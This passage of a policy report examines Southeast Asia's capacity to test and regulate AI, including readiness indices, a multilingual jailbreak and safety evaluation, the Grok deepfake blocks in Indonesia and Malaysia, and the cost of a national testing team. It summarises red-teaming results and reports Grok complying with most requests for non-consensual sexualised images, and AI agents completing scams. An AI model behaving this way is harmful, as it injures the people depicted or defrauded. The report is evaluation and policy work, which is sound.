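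Much of their evidence comes from fieldwork in Jordan, but they also cite a study of smart homes in China, based on interviews with 26 migrant domestic workers and five agency staff. The workers lived under their employers' cameras. China's data protection law nominally covered them, but in practice they couldn't understand or use its procedures. An index would have recorded the law without showing that these workers couldn't use it.

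Donors use readiness scores to decide where to send help. Albayaydh and Flechais estimate that the scores shape hundreds of millions of dollars of spending in poorer countries. A government that wants a better score has a reason to publish another strategy before it trains inspectors, because the strategy is cheaper.

The best defence of assessing institutions, which Albayaydh and Flechais largely accept, is that officials can describe them and researchers can compare them across dozens of countries at an affordable cost. Institutions are also necessary, since a patient in Vientiane can't complain to an agency that doesn't exist. Prabhakar and colleagues' framework scores what the policies of China, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and others provide on paper, and they acknowledge that it doesn't estimate how well enforcement works. They also exclude computing power and national wealth from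 the score, so neither can make up for weak protections.

Robert Opp, the chief digital officer of the United Nations Development Programme, says in a foreword to the responsible AI index that low implementation scores in developing countries reflect shortages of money, infrastructure and technical skill, not just a lack of ambition. This is a good reason not to treat a low score as a sign of bad faith, but it doesn't answer the criticism of high scores, which are more likely to mislead in this region.

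The World Internet Conference's researchers tried to answer the criticism by asking for proof of action, which is a real improvement on counting documents. Their rules distinguish adopting a law from carrying it out, and many of the higher grades require a record of an investigation, an inspection or a response to a real incident. For example, a country can't get an A for incident reporting until its officials have received or handled an incident.

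A country may need to do little to get an A for laws and policies. The grade requires an investigation of a specific product and some kind of AI legislation, which can be a promotion act that imposes no duties. Japan has its AI Act, and in January 2026 it opened an inquiry into Grok, so it should get an A under these rules. But the law gave the government no way to make X cooperate. A stricter rule would also require the company to have changed something.

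UNESCO's readiness assessment avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rank countries. A government and local experts work through a long questionnaire on the country's laws, society, economy, education and technology, and the result is a report with recommendations. The method depends on the government's cooperation, and the reports are hard to compare. But it suits countries such as Laos and Timor-Leste, because a list of missing skills is more useful to their governments than knowing how many points they are behind Cambodia.

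## Does spending little do harm, or is it a reasonable choice?

A government can score badly on a readiness index and still spend its money sensibly. Laos, for example, doesn't build frontier models, and it has schools and hospitals to pay for. But if it leaves safety testing to richer countries, it relies on them to look for faults that mostly hurt people in Laos.

### The case for spending little

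Most countries in the region import their AI, so they can benefit from safety work that others pay for. If Britain's AI Security Institute finds a dangerous fault in an American chatbot and the developer fixes it, users in Manila and Vientiane get the fix too. A Cambodian team with $1 million a year would probably add little by looking for the same faults as an institute with £66 million. The Cambodian team might not even see a new model before release, since Anthropic didn't give Mythos to Japan's institute despite having a cooperation agreement with it.

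Countries also have good reasons to wait before writing rules. The EU has postponed some of its own duties for high-risk AI systems, so a country that copied them early would have taken on a problem that the EU hadn't solved. Okolo and Raji cite critics who think that European rules fit poorer countries badly, because those countries have different economies, social norms and ability to enforce laws. Older laws already cover many harms, as Thailand's central bank showed with its rules on mobile banking.

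Poorer states also have more urgent problems. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Spending a million dollars on teaching them to read has a fairly predictable benefit, while nobody knows what spending it on model evaluation would achieve in Timor-Leste. Some of the people trained with that money would also leave the country. By another estimate in the same chapter, 42% of top AI researchers move abroad, though newly trained testers in Timor-Leste may get fewer job offers than those researchers do.

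The case for spending little is much weaker for Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which can afford both teachers and people to test AI models. Japan and South Korea also build their own models, and foreign institutes have little reason to test a Korean model that hardly anyone outside South Korea uses.

Putting off a law is also easier to defend than putting off recruitment. Waiting does little harm if a government can catch up quickly once it sees a problem, but governments in the region haven't been quick. Japan's institute has been slow to hire, and Vietnam's AI law took effect without its reporting portal. A country that starts looking for testers only after a serious incident could easily wait a year or two for them.

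### When every country leaves the work to others

Relying on foreign testing can make sense for each country and still leave all of them worse off. Suppose five countries use the same chatbot. A testing programme run by any one of them would cost $10 million and prevent $4 million of harm in each country, because the developer would fix the faults for everybody. The programme would prevent $20 million of harm in total, but only $4 million of that would be in the country that paid for it.

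| Other countries that pay | Net gain for a country that pays | Net gain for a country that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All four | $10 million | $16 million |
| Two | $2 million | $8 million |
| None | A loss of $6 million | $0 |

The five governments face what economists call a free-rider problem. Each country is $6 million better off if it doesn't pay, whatever the others do. But if none of them pays, nobody tests the chatbot and each country gains nothing, when each could have gained $10 million.

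The problem arises only if the benefits spread to other countries. Suppose Thailand spends $10 million on testing the chatbot in Thai, which prevents $12 million of harm in Thailand and none elsewhere. Thailand gains $2 million even if it acts alone. It can't leave this work to the other four countries, because they would gain nothing by paying for it.

Leaving the work to others may even be best for the whole group. If Britain has already found most of the chatbot's faults, another programme might prevent only $1 million of harm in each of the five countries. It would cost $10 million and prevent $5 million of harm, so nobody should pay for it. A small state considering testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities is probably in a similar position, as long as Britain keeps testing and developers keep fixing what it finds.

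Neither condition is certain. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, and Britain could do the same. A developer's fix doesn't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Still, the example suggests that a small budget would do most good if spent on finding faults that foreign institutes have no reason to look for.

### How well do safeguards work in other languages?

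Language is the most obvious place to look for such faults. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore's safety institute led the test, and Japan, South Korea, Britain and several others took part.

The institutes started with 699 English prompts, including 251 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The rest covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and breaches of intellectual property. They produced over 6,000 translated prompts across the other nine languages, although some languages got only part of the set. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the grades. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't help or encourage the user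 to do harm.

The human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so weak safeguards aren't limited to languages with little of it, such as Lao. English did worse than other languages on privacy, trailing the best of them by 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

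The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language, since the two models' averages were more than 11 points apart. A Malaysian ministry could therefore reduce its risk by buying the safer model. But Vij and colleagues don't say which model got which score, so the ministry would have to test the models itself.

A government would also need people who speak the language, because automatic grading makes mistakes. The AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 10.6% of the Mandarin ones and 6.7% of the Korean ones. Most often, a model had opened with a warning but then given harmful information, and the grader passed the answer because of the warning.

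The work on Cantonese illustrates what happens when a place has no tester of its own taking part. Canada's institute translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts about malicious uses no longer made sense in that setting. It found that unacceptable answers were about as common in Cantonese as in English, which is reassuring, but it used a small part of the prompt set and left out the jailbreaks.

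Malay was the only language native to Southeast Asia in the test. The models sometimes confused it with similar languages, or gave a warning followed by partly harmful instructions. The test did not include Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer, Lao or Burmese, and the results for Malay are a poor guide to them. Ee and Kraprayoon mention some work from Thailand itself, a program called Typhoon2-Safety that screens AI-generated text in Thai.

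The joint test has other limits, which Vij and colleagues acknowledge. Most results come from a single run, and few people reviewed each language. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe today's best models. The test is good evidence that local speakers find faults that an automatic check misses, but it can't show how many people those faults have hurt, because an unacceptable answer doesn't necessarily injure anyone.

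### Scams

Online fraud is the best-documented local harm that AI could make worse. Ee and Kraprayoon cite an estimate that Americans alone lost $3.5 billion in 2023 to criminal networks that run scams from Southeast Asia. They also describe an experiment in which AI agents completed scams without human help in 36% of attempts. Agents have become much more capable since the article appeared in February 2025, so the success rate is probably higher now.

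The $3.5 billion includes every scam, whether or not the criminals used AI. If AI raised their takings by 10%, Americans would lose an extra $350 million a year at the 2023 level, but the 10% is only an assumption. Without knowing the real figure, a government can't work out how much to spend preventing AI-assisted fraud.

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that safety tests should reflect how the region's criminals work. A general test might measure whether a model helps a skilled hacker in a laboratory. A scam centre in Myanmar has different skills and constraints. Some of its workers are trafficking victims, and its targets may be in countries with few cybersecurity staff. Local police and banks know more about this than an evaluator in London does. The same goes for extremist groups in Indonesia and the Philippines, although Ee and Kraprayoon found limited evidence that terrorists use AI directly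 in their operations.

Many of the victims live abroad, however. If Cambodia paid for a programme that made its scam centres less effective, much of the benefit would go to people in America, China or Singapore, so Cambodia would have the same reason to hold back as the countries in the free-rider example. AI safety work also may not be the best way to reduce these losses. Criminals can run an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, whereas police raids or tighter checks on bank transfers would work whichever model they used.

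### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia and Malaysia had no AI law in January 2026, but they were the first countries to block Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, as Ng and Tarigan (2026) report in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. Users were making sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day.

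According to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission first sent notices to X and its sister company xAI, which develops Grok, on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards and citing a 1998 communications law. In its replies, X relied mostly on users to report bad images, which the commission decided didn't address the risks in the tool's design. Indonesia used a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*.

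Trajano (2026) argues in *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, that religious conservatism doesn't explain these decisions, because other conservative countries didn't act. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines (which announced its own block on 15 January) had all blocked websites or platforms before, for reasons such as pornography and gambling. They already had the legal powers and technical procedures. This strongly supports the view that existing laws can deal with many AI harms.

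On 14 January X stopped Grok's public account from producing images that put real people in revealing clothing. xAI also blocked such images in places where they are illegal, but didn't name those places. The Asian blocks on Grok may have helped bring about these changes, but there was other pressure too. The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), a Reuters list of government responses, includes an Indian order from 2 January and demands from California on 14 January. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation on 12 January.

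All three Southeast Asian governments then agreed to restore access based on the company's assurances. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after X confirmed at a meeting that the safeguards were in place, according to SoyaCincau's *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (2026). Indonesia began restoring access after X sent a written plan, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. The Philippines accepted a promise to remove the image-editing tools. Malaysia and Indonesia said they would keep checking, and Indonesia threatened to block Grok again if it found violations.

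Nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States tested Grok by giving it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person hadn't agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January, after Malaysia had lifted its block. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters report, says ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so the fault was avoidable.

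These results don't prove that X misled Malaysia. Grok might have refused the same requests in Kuala Lumpur, because xAI's restrictions depended on the user's location. Only a test inside Malaysia could settle that. At ten minutes each, 98 requests would have taken about two working days and required no knowledge of how a model works.

In June, after the blocks had ended, the magazine WIRED found that Grok was still hosting explicit fake images of well-known women, and xAI removed the ones WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Blocking can force a company to negotiate, but officials have to test the product afterwards to know whether the negotiation fixed the problem.

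Blocking a product is also harder when people depend on it. Most people in Jakarta could manage without Grok for a few weeks. A government would hesitate much longer before cutting off a model that its hospitals and banks used every day, and would need a more precise remedy than a block.

### Do better-prepared countries do better?

The Grok case allows a rough comparison because the same product caused the same kind of harm in many countries at once. The table lists five governments' first public responses alongside their 2025 ranks in the Oxford Insights index of government readiness for AI.

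| Country | World rank for readiness | Response in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 | Disclosed on 20 January that it was in talks with X |
| Japan | 14 | Disclosed on 16 January that it had asked X for improvements |
| Malaysia | 37 | Sent notices on 3 and 8 January, blocked Grok on 11 January |
| Indonesia | 42 | Blocked Grok on 10 January |
| Philippines | 49 | Announced a block on 15 January |

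The three lowest-ranked countries took the strongest action, and all three acted before either of the other two had commented publicly. Japan had an AI law and a safety institute, but Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports that on 16 January it was still waiting for X to reply.

Singapore has the most experienced testers in Southeast Asia. *S'pore in talks with X* (Koh, 2026) quotes its media regulator as saying that X had taken steps to stop Grok from producing such images. A week later, the second Reuters test found that Grok was still producing them in other countries. The regulator may have run its own checks privately. If it didn't, Singapore relied on X's word, as Malaysia did, even though it had people who could have tested the claim.

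The comparison is evidence against the idea that a country with more AI institutions will automatically respond faster, but five countries and one scandal are too few to establish a rule. Singapore and Japan may simply prefer quiet talks, and Singapore's users got the changes X made worldwide without losing access to Grok. The index also measures readiness to use AI, not just readiness to control it.

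Britain's experience suggests that money and staff make a regulator's checks better more than they make them faster. In February Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). Ofcom can also demand records and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that evidence Ofcom had gathered showed accounts without a verified adult user could sometimes reach pornography on X, and that X fixed the fault at once when Ofcom raised it.

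That fault had little to do with the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation. The main question, whether X broke its duty to protect people from illegal content, was still open in October, nine months after the investigation began. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that British law also limits what Ofcom can do about chatbots that aren't part of a social network. A well-funded regulator can therefore be slow and lack some powers, but it doesn't have to accept a company's assurances.

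It is even harder to tell whether people in better-prepared countries suffer less harm from AI. The readiness indices measure laws and institutions, not the number of victims. Comparing incident totals would be misleading, because countries with good reporting systems record more incidents, and few of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed have such systems. A fair study would require running the same survey of fraud victims, or the same test of AI products, in several countries with different levels of spending. Until someone does that, the claim that low spending has caused more harm in this region remains plausible but unproven.

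### Are safety institutes looking at the right risks?

People who want much more spending disagree about whether it should go to safety institutes. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that the institutes study frontier models and dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while nobody checks the systems that already decide who gets welfare or medical attention. They looked for independent audits of AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in ten years. They found no fully published audit of a system in use in Southeast Asia.

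A case from Latin America shows what an audit can find. A government used a model to identify children at risk, and the model's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk. But the model predicted which children the state would separate from their families, which happens to about 3 in 1,000, and it missed 27% of them. It also suggested alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores.

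In a population of a million children, that would mean 50,000 alerts. About 3,000 children would be separated from their families, and the alerts would include roughly 2,190 of them and miss the other 810. Only about one alert in 23 would concern a child who was later separated. A caseworker who had heard only the 0.94 figure could badly overestimate how well the model works. A test for hacking skills or biological knowledge would not reveal these problems, and the institutions that commissioned the audit never published it.

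Galdon Clavell and Magaard have an interest in the matter, since they work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors. Their count also leaves out private checks, such as a central bank's review of a lender's credit model. But the welfare audit is specific enough to serve as evidence by itself, and anyone who thinks the count is too low can refute it by pointing to more published audits.

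Their description of the institutes is too sweeping for this region, because those in Singapore and Japan already do a good deal besides frontier testing. Singapore's joint exercise tested two fairly small models on privacy and ordinary crime, and participants in its 2026 red-teaming challenge looked for leaks of private data from AI applications. Japan's programme includes guidelines for health care and finance, as well as research on robots that work beside people.

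The objection is stronger for systems in use. A model can pass every test in Singapore and still do harm in an Indonesian welfare office that feeds it old records or misunderstands its scores. Checking for this requires examining the office's data and how its staff use the results, which model evaluators don't normally see. Eticas has done lighter assessments of 13 AI projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, including one for coastal communities in Indonesia, and found problems worth fixing in all of them. Most of the projects were at an early stage, when fixes are cheap.

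Testing frontier models still matters to Southeast Asia, because a model that helps criminals break into banks is dangerous wherever it was built. But other governments already pay for some of that work, and they have little reason to audit the AI used in an Indonesian welfare office. If Indonesia can afford only one of the two, the audit is probably the better use of its money.

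## What would close the gap, and at what cost?

A team of 30 people who could test chatbots in local languages and audit the AI in a welfare office would cost a Southeast Asian country roughly $3.4 million a year. The larger economies can afford that, but finding 30 suitable people would be harder. Most current proposals involve sharing the region's few specialists, training more or borrowing some from abroad.

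### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia proposed a regional safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE, when it chaired ASEAN in 2025. ASEAN's digital ministers backed the project that January, and Malaysia's digital ministry then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025). National leaders adopted a declaration about the network on 26 October 2025.

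The ASEAN AI Safety Network is supposed to help governments share knowledge, coordinate research and develop safeguards. It would support two existing groups, the regular meeting of senior digital officials and a Singapore-led working group on AI governance. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as voluntary and non-binding, so it couldn't make a company hand over a model or a government adopt a rule.

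The declaration left digital ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would fund it, with Malaysia bringing them a proposal. In January 2026 the ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's minister, Gobind, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). In July ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao, promised in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) that the network would be "formally established within this year". By then, almost nine months after the leaders' declaration, the region had a mandate and a host city but no working body.

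Southeast Asian countries have good reason to work together on AI safety. KRI (2025) points to the scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia, and puts worldwide losses at $18–37 billion in 2023. No country can deal with these centres alone. A shared record of incidents would let a bank in Bangkok learn from a fraud in Manila, and common standards would save companies money. KRI also expects a bloc of 700 million people to get more out of large technology companies than its members could separately.

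Bargaining is the cheapest of these jobs, because a few diplomats can coordinate a position. Gonzalez reports in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* that the head of MyDIGITAL, which helped prepare the network, wants it to give members a "better voice on the global stage". Testing models together would cost more, because it would require a permanent technical staff.

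ASEAN's usual way of sharing costs would make that difficult. Under its charter, all members contribute equally to the running costs of the main secretariat. If the 11 members split the cost of the $3.4 million team equally, each would pay about $310,000 a year. That is a small sum for Singapore, but Timor-Leste could reasonably prefer to spend it on teachers. Malaysia could avoid the problem by paying for the secretariat itself and asking richer members or donors to fund the testing.

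### The digital economy agreement

ASEAN has had more success with trade. Its members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiations. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as the bloc's first stand-alone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and takes effect after 180 days, in May 2027.

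Kao describes the AI part of this as cooperation that prepares for later regulation, so it would be wrong to call it an ASEAN AI law. The first projects are likely to be payment systems, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, none of which requires anyone to test an AI model. Governments and companies will pay for those projects because they expect to save money on paperwork, but they mostly lack that motive to fund safety work.

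The agreement could still help indirectly. It strengthens cooperation against online scams, and it lets countries that are ready arrange to move data in particular industries, subject to safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security. Such an arrangement might make it easier for two central banks to exchange records of AI-assisted fraud.

### How consensus limits both

Under ASEAN's consensus rule, a proposal has to be acceptable to Singapore, which prefers voluntary frameworks, to Vietnam, which has a binding law, and to Myanmar's military-backed government, which is fighting a civil war. The easiest text for all of them to accept is one that imposes no obligations, and the safety network fits that description fairly well.

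ASEAN's economic agreements allow an approach called "ASEAN Minus X", in which two or more members start a project and the others join when they are ready. The digital economy agreement works in a similar way, and Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, praised it for not holding everyone to the pace of the slowest member. Chua and colleagues suggest using the same method for AI safety. Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam could, for instance, begin to exchange incident reports next year without waiting for Laos to set up an office to handle them.

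The method suits testing and research, where the countries that go first lose nothing if others stay out. It works badly against scam centres because the states where they operate could stay out, and without those states' police cooperation, their neighbours could do little more than warn each other.

### Singapore's year as chair

Singapore takes over as ASEAN chair in 2027 and has more testers and tools than any other member. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, has promised to invest more in shared language models, governance toolkits and training, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). She also wants to bring the region's approaches to AI governance closer together. Singapore has already trained an open model, SEA-LION, on Southeast Asian languages, and people have downloaded it more than 200,000 times.

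These tools would fix a real problem at little cost to the neighbours, since Singapore pays to develop them, and no one needs ASEAN's consent to download them. But safety isn't the main theme of Singapore's plans. Teo's first priority is getting small businesses to use AI, and Gan's two economic priorities are closer integration within ASEAN and more cooperation with outside partners. If the small-business campaign succeeds, thousands of small firms will use AI systems that no one in their country has the staff to check.

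Teo also warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", in which a country tries to own everything from the chips to the applications. Most countries can't afford that, and Teo would rather they learned to govern AI and choose their own suppliers. The advice is convenient for Singapore, which sells services to the region, but it's sound on cost, because a country needs far less money to test a foreign model well than to build its own.

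### The ten recommendations

The most complete list of proposals comes from Chua and colleagues, whose survey ends with four recommendations for ASEAN and six for national governments. They fall into five groups by purpose:

| Purpose | What they recommend | Problem it addresses | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make rules compatible | A regional guide to which national rules count as equivalent, instead of one ASEAN law | Companies facing 11 different sets of rules | Governments, mostly in officials' time |
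| Share the work | Joint research, training, data and computing; each country concentrates on what it does best | Small countries repeating each other's work | Richer members and donors |
| Prepare for frontier AI | A common ASEAN position on catastrophic risks; regular national reviews of new AI | Policies written for older systems | Donors, for a regional task force |
| Make national policy work | Cheap steps first; better data and follow-through; clear procedures for making decisions | Plans that nobody carries out | National budgets, with small grants |
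| Deal with outsiders | Partnerships with several powers; a bigger role in summits and technical standards | Rules written without the region | National budgets |

The third group includes the boldest idea, a special ASEAN task force on frontier and catastrophic risks. It would track new AI systems, run planning exercises and keep a pool of experts to represent the region where international standards are written. Chua and colleagues suggest paying for it from Japanese and European funds that already support ASEAN. They also propose closing it or merging it into the working group after a review, unless every member agrees to keep it. This rule would let a single government stop the task force from continuing after it was no longer needed, but also let one end it just as it became useful.

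The weakest part of Chua and colleagues' proposal is the baseline for every country, which could include a national AI strategy, a broad set of voluntary rules and some policy on frontier AI. A government could meet all three requirements by publishing documents, without having anyone who can test AI systems. The readiness rankings are a poor guide for the same reason. A better minimum would be a practical capability, such as an office that can receive a complaint about an AI system, run a simple test in the national language and pass the result to someone with the power to act.

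The recommendations list possible donors but no budgets, so it's hard to tell which recommendations a country like Cambodia could afford. Since the survey came out in August 2025, national governments such as Vietnam's and Malaysia's have moved faster than ASEAN.

### Better pay and borrowed staff

Chua and colleagues blame low wages for part of the talent shortage, but none of their ten recommendations is to raise pay. They instead suggest secondments, internships and short research posts, which cost less and don't require justifying to a finance ministry why model testers should earn more than public hospital surgeons.

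A secondment can put a skilled person inside a regulator within months. The lending employer often keeps paying the salary, so the regulator pays almost nothing. Japan is trying this on a larger scale by asking ministries to lend officials to its safety institute. But secondments don't increase the number of specialists. If the Philippines has five people who can run a serious red-teaming exercise, lending two of them to the privacy commission leaves three for everyone else. Secondments from AI companies also raise the risk that an inspector goes easy on a future employer. Chua and colleagues want clear rules on conflicts of interest in AI policymaking.

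Higher pay does more to keep people, and it isn't very expensive for a small team. Singapore's safety fellowship pays roughly $47,000 a year, while the middle of the range for entry-level safety jobs in the United States is $95,000. Raising ten testers from the first salary to the second would cost $480,000 a year before overheads. The higher salary wouldn't match what the big AI companies offer, but it might persuade someone from Jakarta who wants to live near family to come home.

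### Incident reports and existing regulators

Incident reporting is among the biggest gaps worldwide. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate incident reports so that a failure found in one place leads to protection elsewhere. Chua and colleagues propose sharing records for research, including accident logs from driverless cars, misdiagnoses by medical AI and prompt injections (hidden instructions that trick a model into misbehaving).

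Most of the work would fall to government staff, and it could take considerable time under Malaysia's plan to include near misses. According to Xinhua, Gobind told parliament in November 2026 that the system would use specialist ministries' existing channels. The health ministry would help with mental health, and the ministry for women and families with social protection. The government is also working on compulsory responses to crises, including when children become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

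Having existing ministries collect incident reports is a sensible way to start, because a doctor is more likely to report a harmful chatbot to the health ministry than to a new AI office. But the ministries need a central team that can tell whether reports from clinics, schools and banks concern the same model. Without one, each ministry would see too few cases to notice a pattern.

Chua and colleagues lean towards a central agency in countries that are just starting, to avoid overlaps, but sector regulators already have legal powers and know their industries. A country could combine the two by leaving inspections and enforcement to the central bank, the health ministry and the transport authority, and giving all three access to a single testing team. In Laos or Timor-Leste, a few people in one office would be enough.

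### Help from abroad

Japan, South Korea and Singapore belong to the international network of safety institutes, which has run joint tests in several languages. Once a country has its own institute, membership costs little and gives testers methods they would otherwise have to invent. Malaysia could seek to join when its planned institute opens. The World Internet Conference also proposes that institutes record their tests in a form that others can compare and check. A Thai regulator could then use a Korean result instead of repeating the test.

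Much of the help offered is training. Chua and colleagues list a Singaporean course on digital governance and AI for foreign officials, a South Korean digital academy for ASEAN, and Indian research fellowships. Japan plans to help train 100,000 people in AI and other advanced technologies. Few of these trainees will learn to test models, but if one in a thousand did, the region would gain 100 testers, enough for three teams of 30. An ASEAN–Japan text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also covers joint work on AI safety through ASEAN's working group and the new network.

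China has also pledged support for shared infrastructure and training, according to Chua and colleagues. Kao told the Shanghai meeting that ASEAN and China could coordinate more closely on standards and safety norms. In November 2026 Malaysia asked for stronger cooperation between the two on AI rules and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

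Governments also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, a year after China proposed it. Kao's speech that month praised China's leadership on AI but didn't mention the organisation or commit ASEAN to it. The organisation could become a useful source of training and computing power for poor countries. But it would have trouble judging Chinese models neutrally, just as a network led by Western institutes might have trouble judging American ones.

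Relying on one power is risky. The United States, through its foreign aid agency USAID, helped ASEAN write its Responsible AI Roadmap. Washington then cut USAID for reasons unrelated to the roadmap's quality, and the future of the digital projects the agency supported became uncertain.

A dependent country can also end up testing for the risks that worry another country, such as political content for China or biological weapons for Britain. Trainees who learn only one method may not notice what it leaves out.

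Chua and colleagues recommend agreements with the international network, India's safety institute and the Chinese safety association all at once, with ASEAN linking groups that rarely work together. Singapore has the staff to do this, but a ministry with two AI officials doesn't, since every partnership brings meetings, forms and visiting delegations. Such a ministry should probably accept training from whoever offers it, test any model it buys with at least one tool from a country other than the seller's, and leave the diplomacy to ASEAN.

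In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, argued at the United Nations for common rules, shared testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks, as reported in CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). An agreed testing standard would help small states. Vietnam could ask an American developer for results in a recognised format, and the developer couldn't object that every country wants something different.

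But the proposal depends on the United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, accepting checks on their own companies. The UN held its first government-level dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, and Kao reported that it ended with a call for concrete action before governments meet again in 2027. Even if the talks go well, a new institution is likely to be years away, so governments should not wait for it before hiring testers.

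### What 30 testers would cost

A middle-income country in Southeast Asia that wanted its own testing team could staff it with 30 people: ten experienced engineers to design the tests and investigate hard cases, ten junior testers, six reviewers who know the country's languages and industries, and four people to handle management, legal questions and incident reports.

We use the Singapore fellowship's $47,000 a year as regional pay and the American figure of $95,000 as international pay. Computing for 20 projects a year would cost $600,000 at the Singapore fellowship's limit of $30,000 per project. We assume that pensions, offices, security and travel add 50% to the salary bill.

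| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Everyone on regional pay | Ten engineers on international pay | Everyone on international pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 1.41 | 1.89 | 2.85 |
| Other staff costs | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.43 |
| Computing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Total** | **2.72** | **3.44** | **4.88** |

The middle column is probably the best choice. It costs about $720,000 more than paying everyone the regional rate, and the extra money goes to the ten people who would be hardest to replace. The total comes to about $115,000 per person, which is plausible because it falls between the $76,000 Japan's institute had before its expansion and the roughly $167,000 the American centre has. At Britain's $440,000 per person, the same team would cost $13 million.

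Malaysia is a useful comparison because it plans to open an institute of this kind. In its 2026 budget the government announced RM2 billion ($500 million at four ringgit to the dollar) for a sovereign AI cloud, a computing service under national control. The team's yearly cost would be 0.7% of that sum, or 3.4% of one year's share if the government spread the spending over five years. That is about ten cents per Malaysian. For a smaller country that spent $40 million a year on AI, the same team would take almost 9% of the budget, and a pooled team would make much more sense.

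### What the team could and couldn't do

The team could easily test chatbots in local languages. Putting the 699 prompts from Singapore's joint exercise to five chatbots in three languages would produce about 10,500 answers. If each answer took three minutes to check, six reviewers could finish in 11 working days, so the team could repeat the exercise every quarter and still have most of the year for other work. It could also check whether a company had fixed a fault, as Malaysia and Indonesia needed to do with Grok, and try to make a government chatbot fail before the public used it.

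Audits of systems in use would take longer, and four or five a year seems realistic. The agency using the system would have to cooperate, so the government should make access a condition of purchase.

The computing budget would be enough to study open-weight models but far too small to build a frontier one. At an assumed $3 an hour per advanced chip, $600,000 would keep about 23 chips running all year. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would need nearly 350 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which South Korea's safety duties begin.

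More money wouldn't remove some other limits. The team couldn't make Anthropic or OpenAI hand over an unreleased model, and Japan's experience suggests that a cooperation agreement may not be enough either. Testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons requires secure facilities and specialists whom few of these countries could spare. The team couldn't order a company to fix anything, so a regulator would need legal powers and the willingness to act on the results.

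### Money or people?

In Japan, a shortage of people is a tighter limit than a shortage of money, since the institute's budget has grown much faster than its staff. Koskinen's unpaid researchers are a partial exception because they lack money rather than skills, but they need steady salaries, which a one-off budget for contractors doesn't provide.

The five larger Southeast Asian countries could each find $3.4 million if their governments cared enough. But together they would need 150 people, about seven times as many as in the training class in Tokyo, and 50 of them would have to be experienced engineers. If all five countries started hiring next year, they would mostly take staff from each other and from Singapore, and wages would rise faster than the number of testers.

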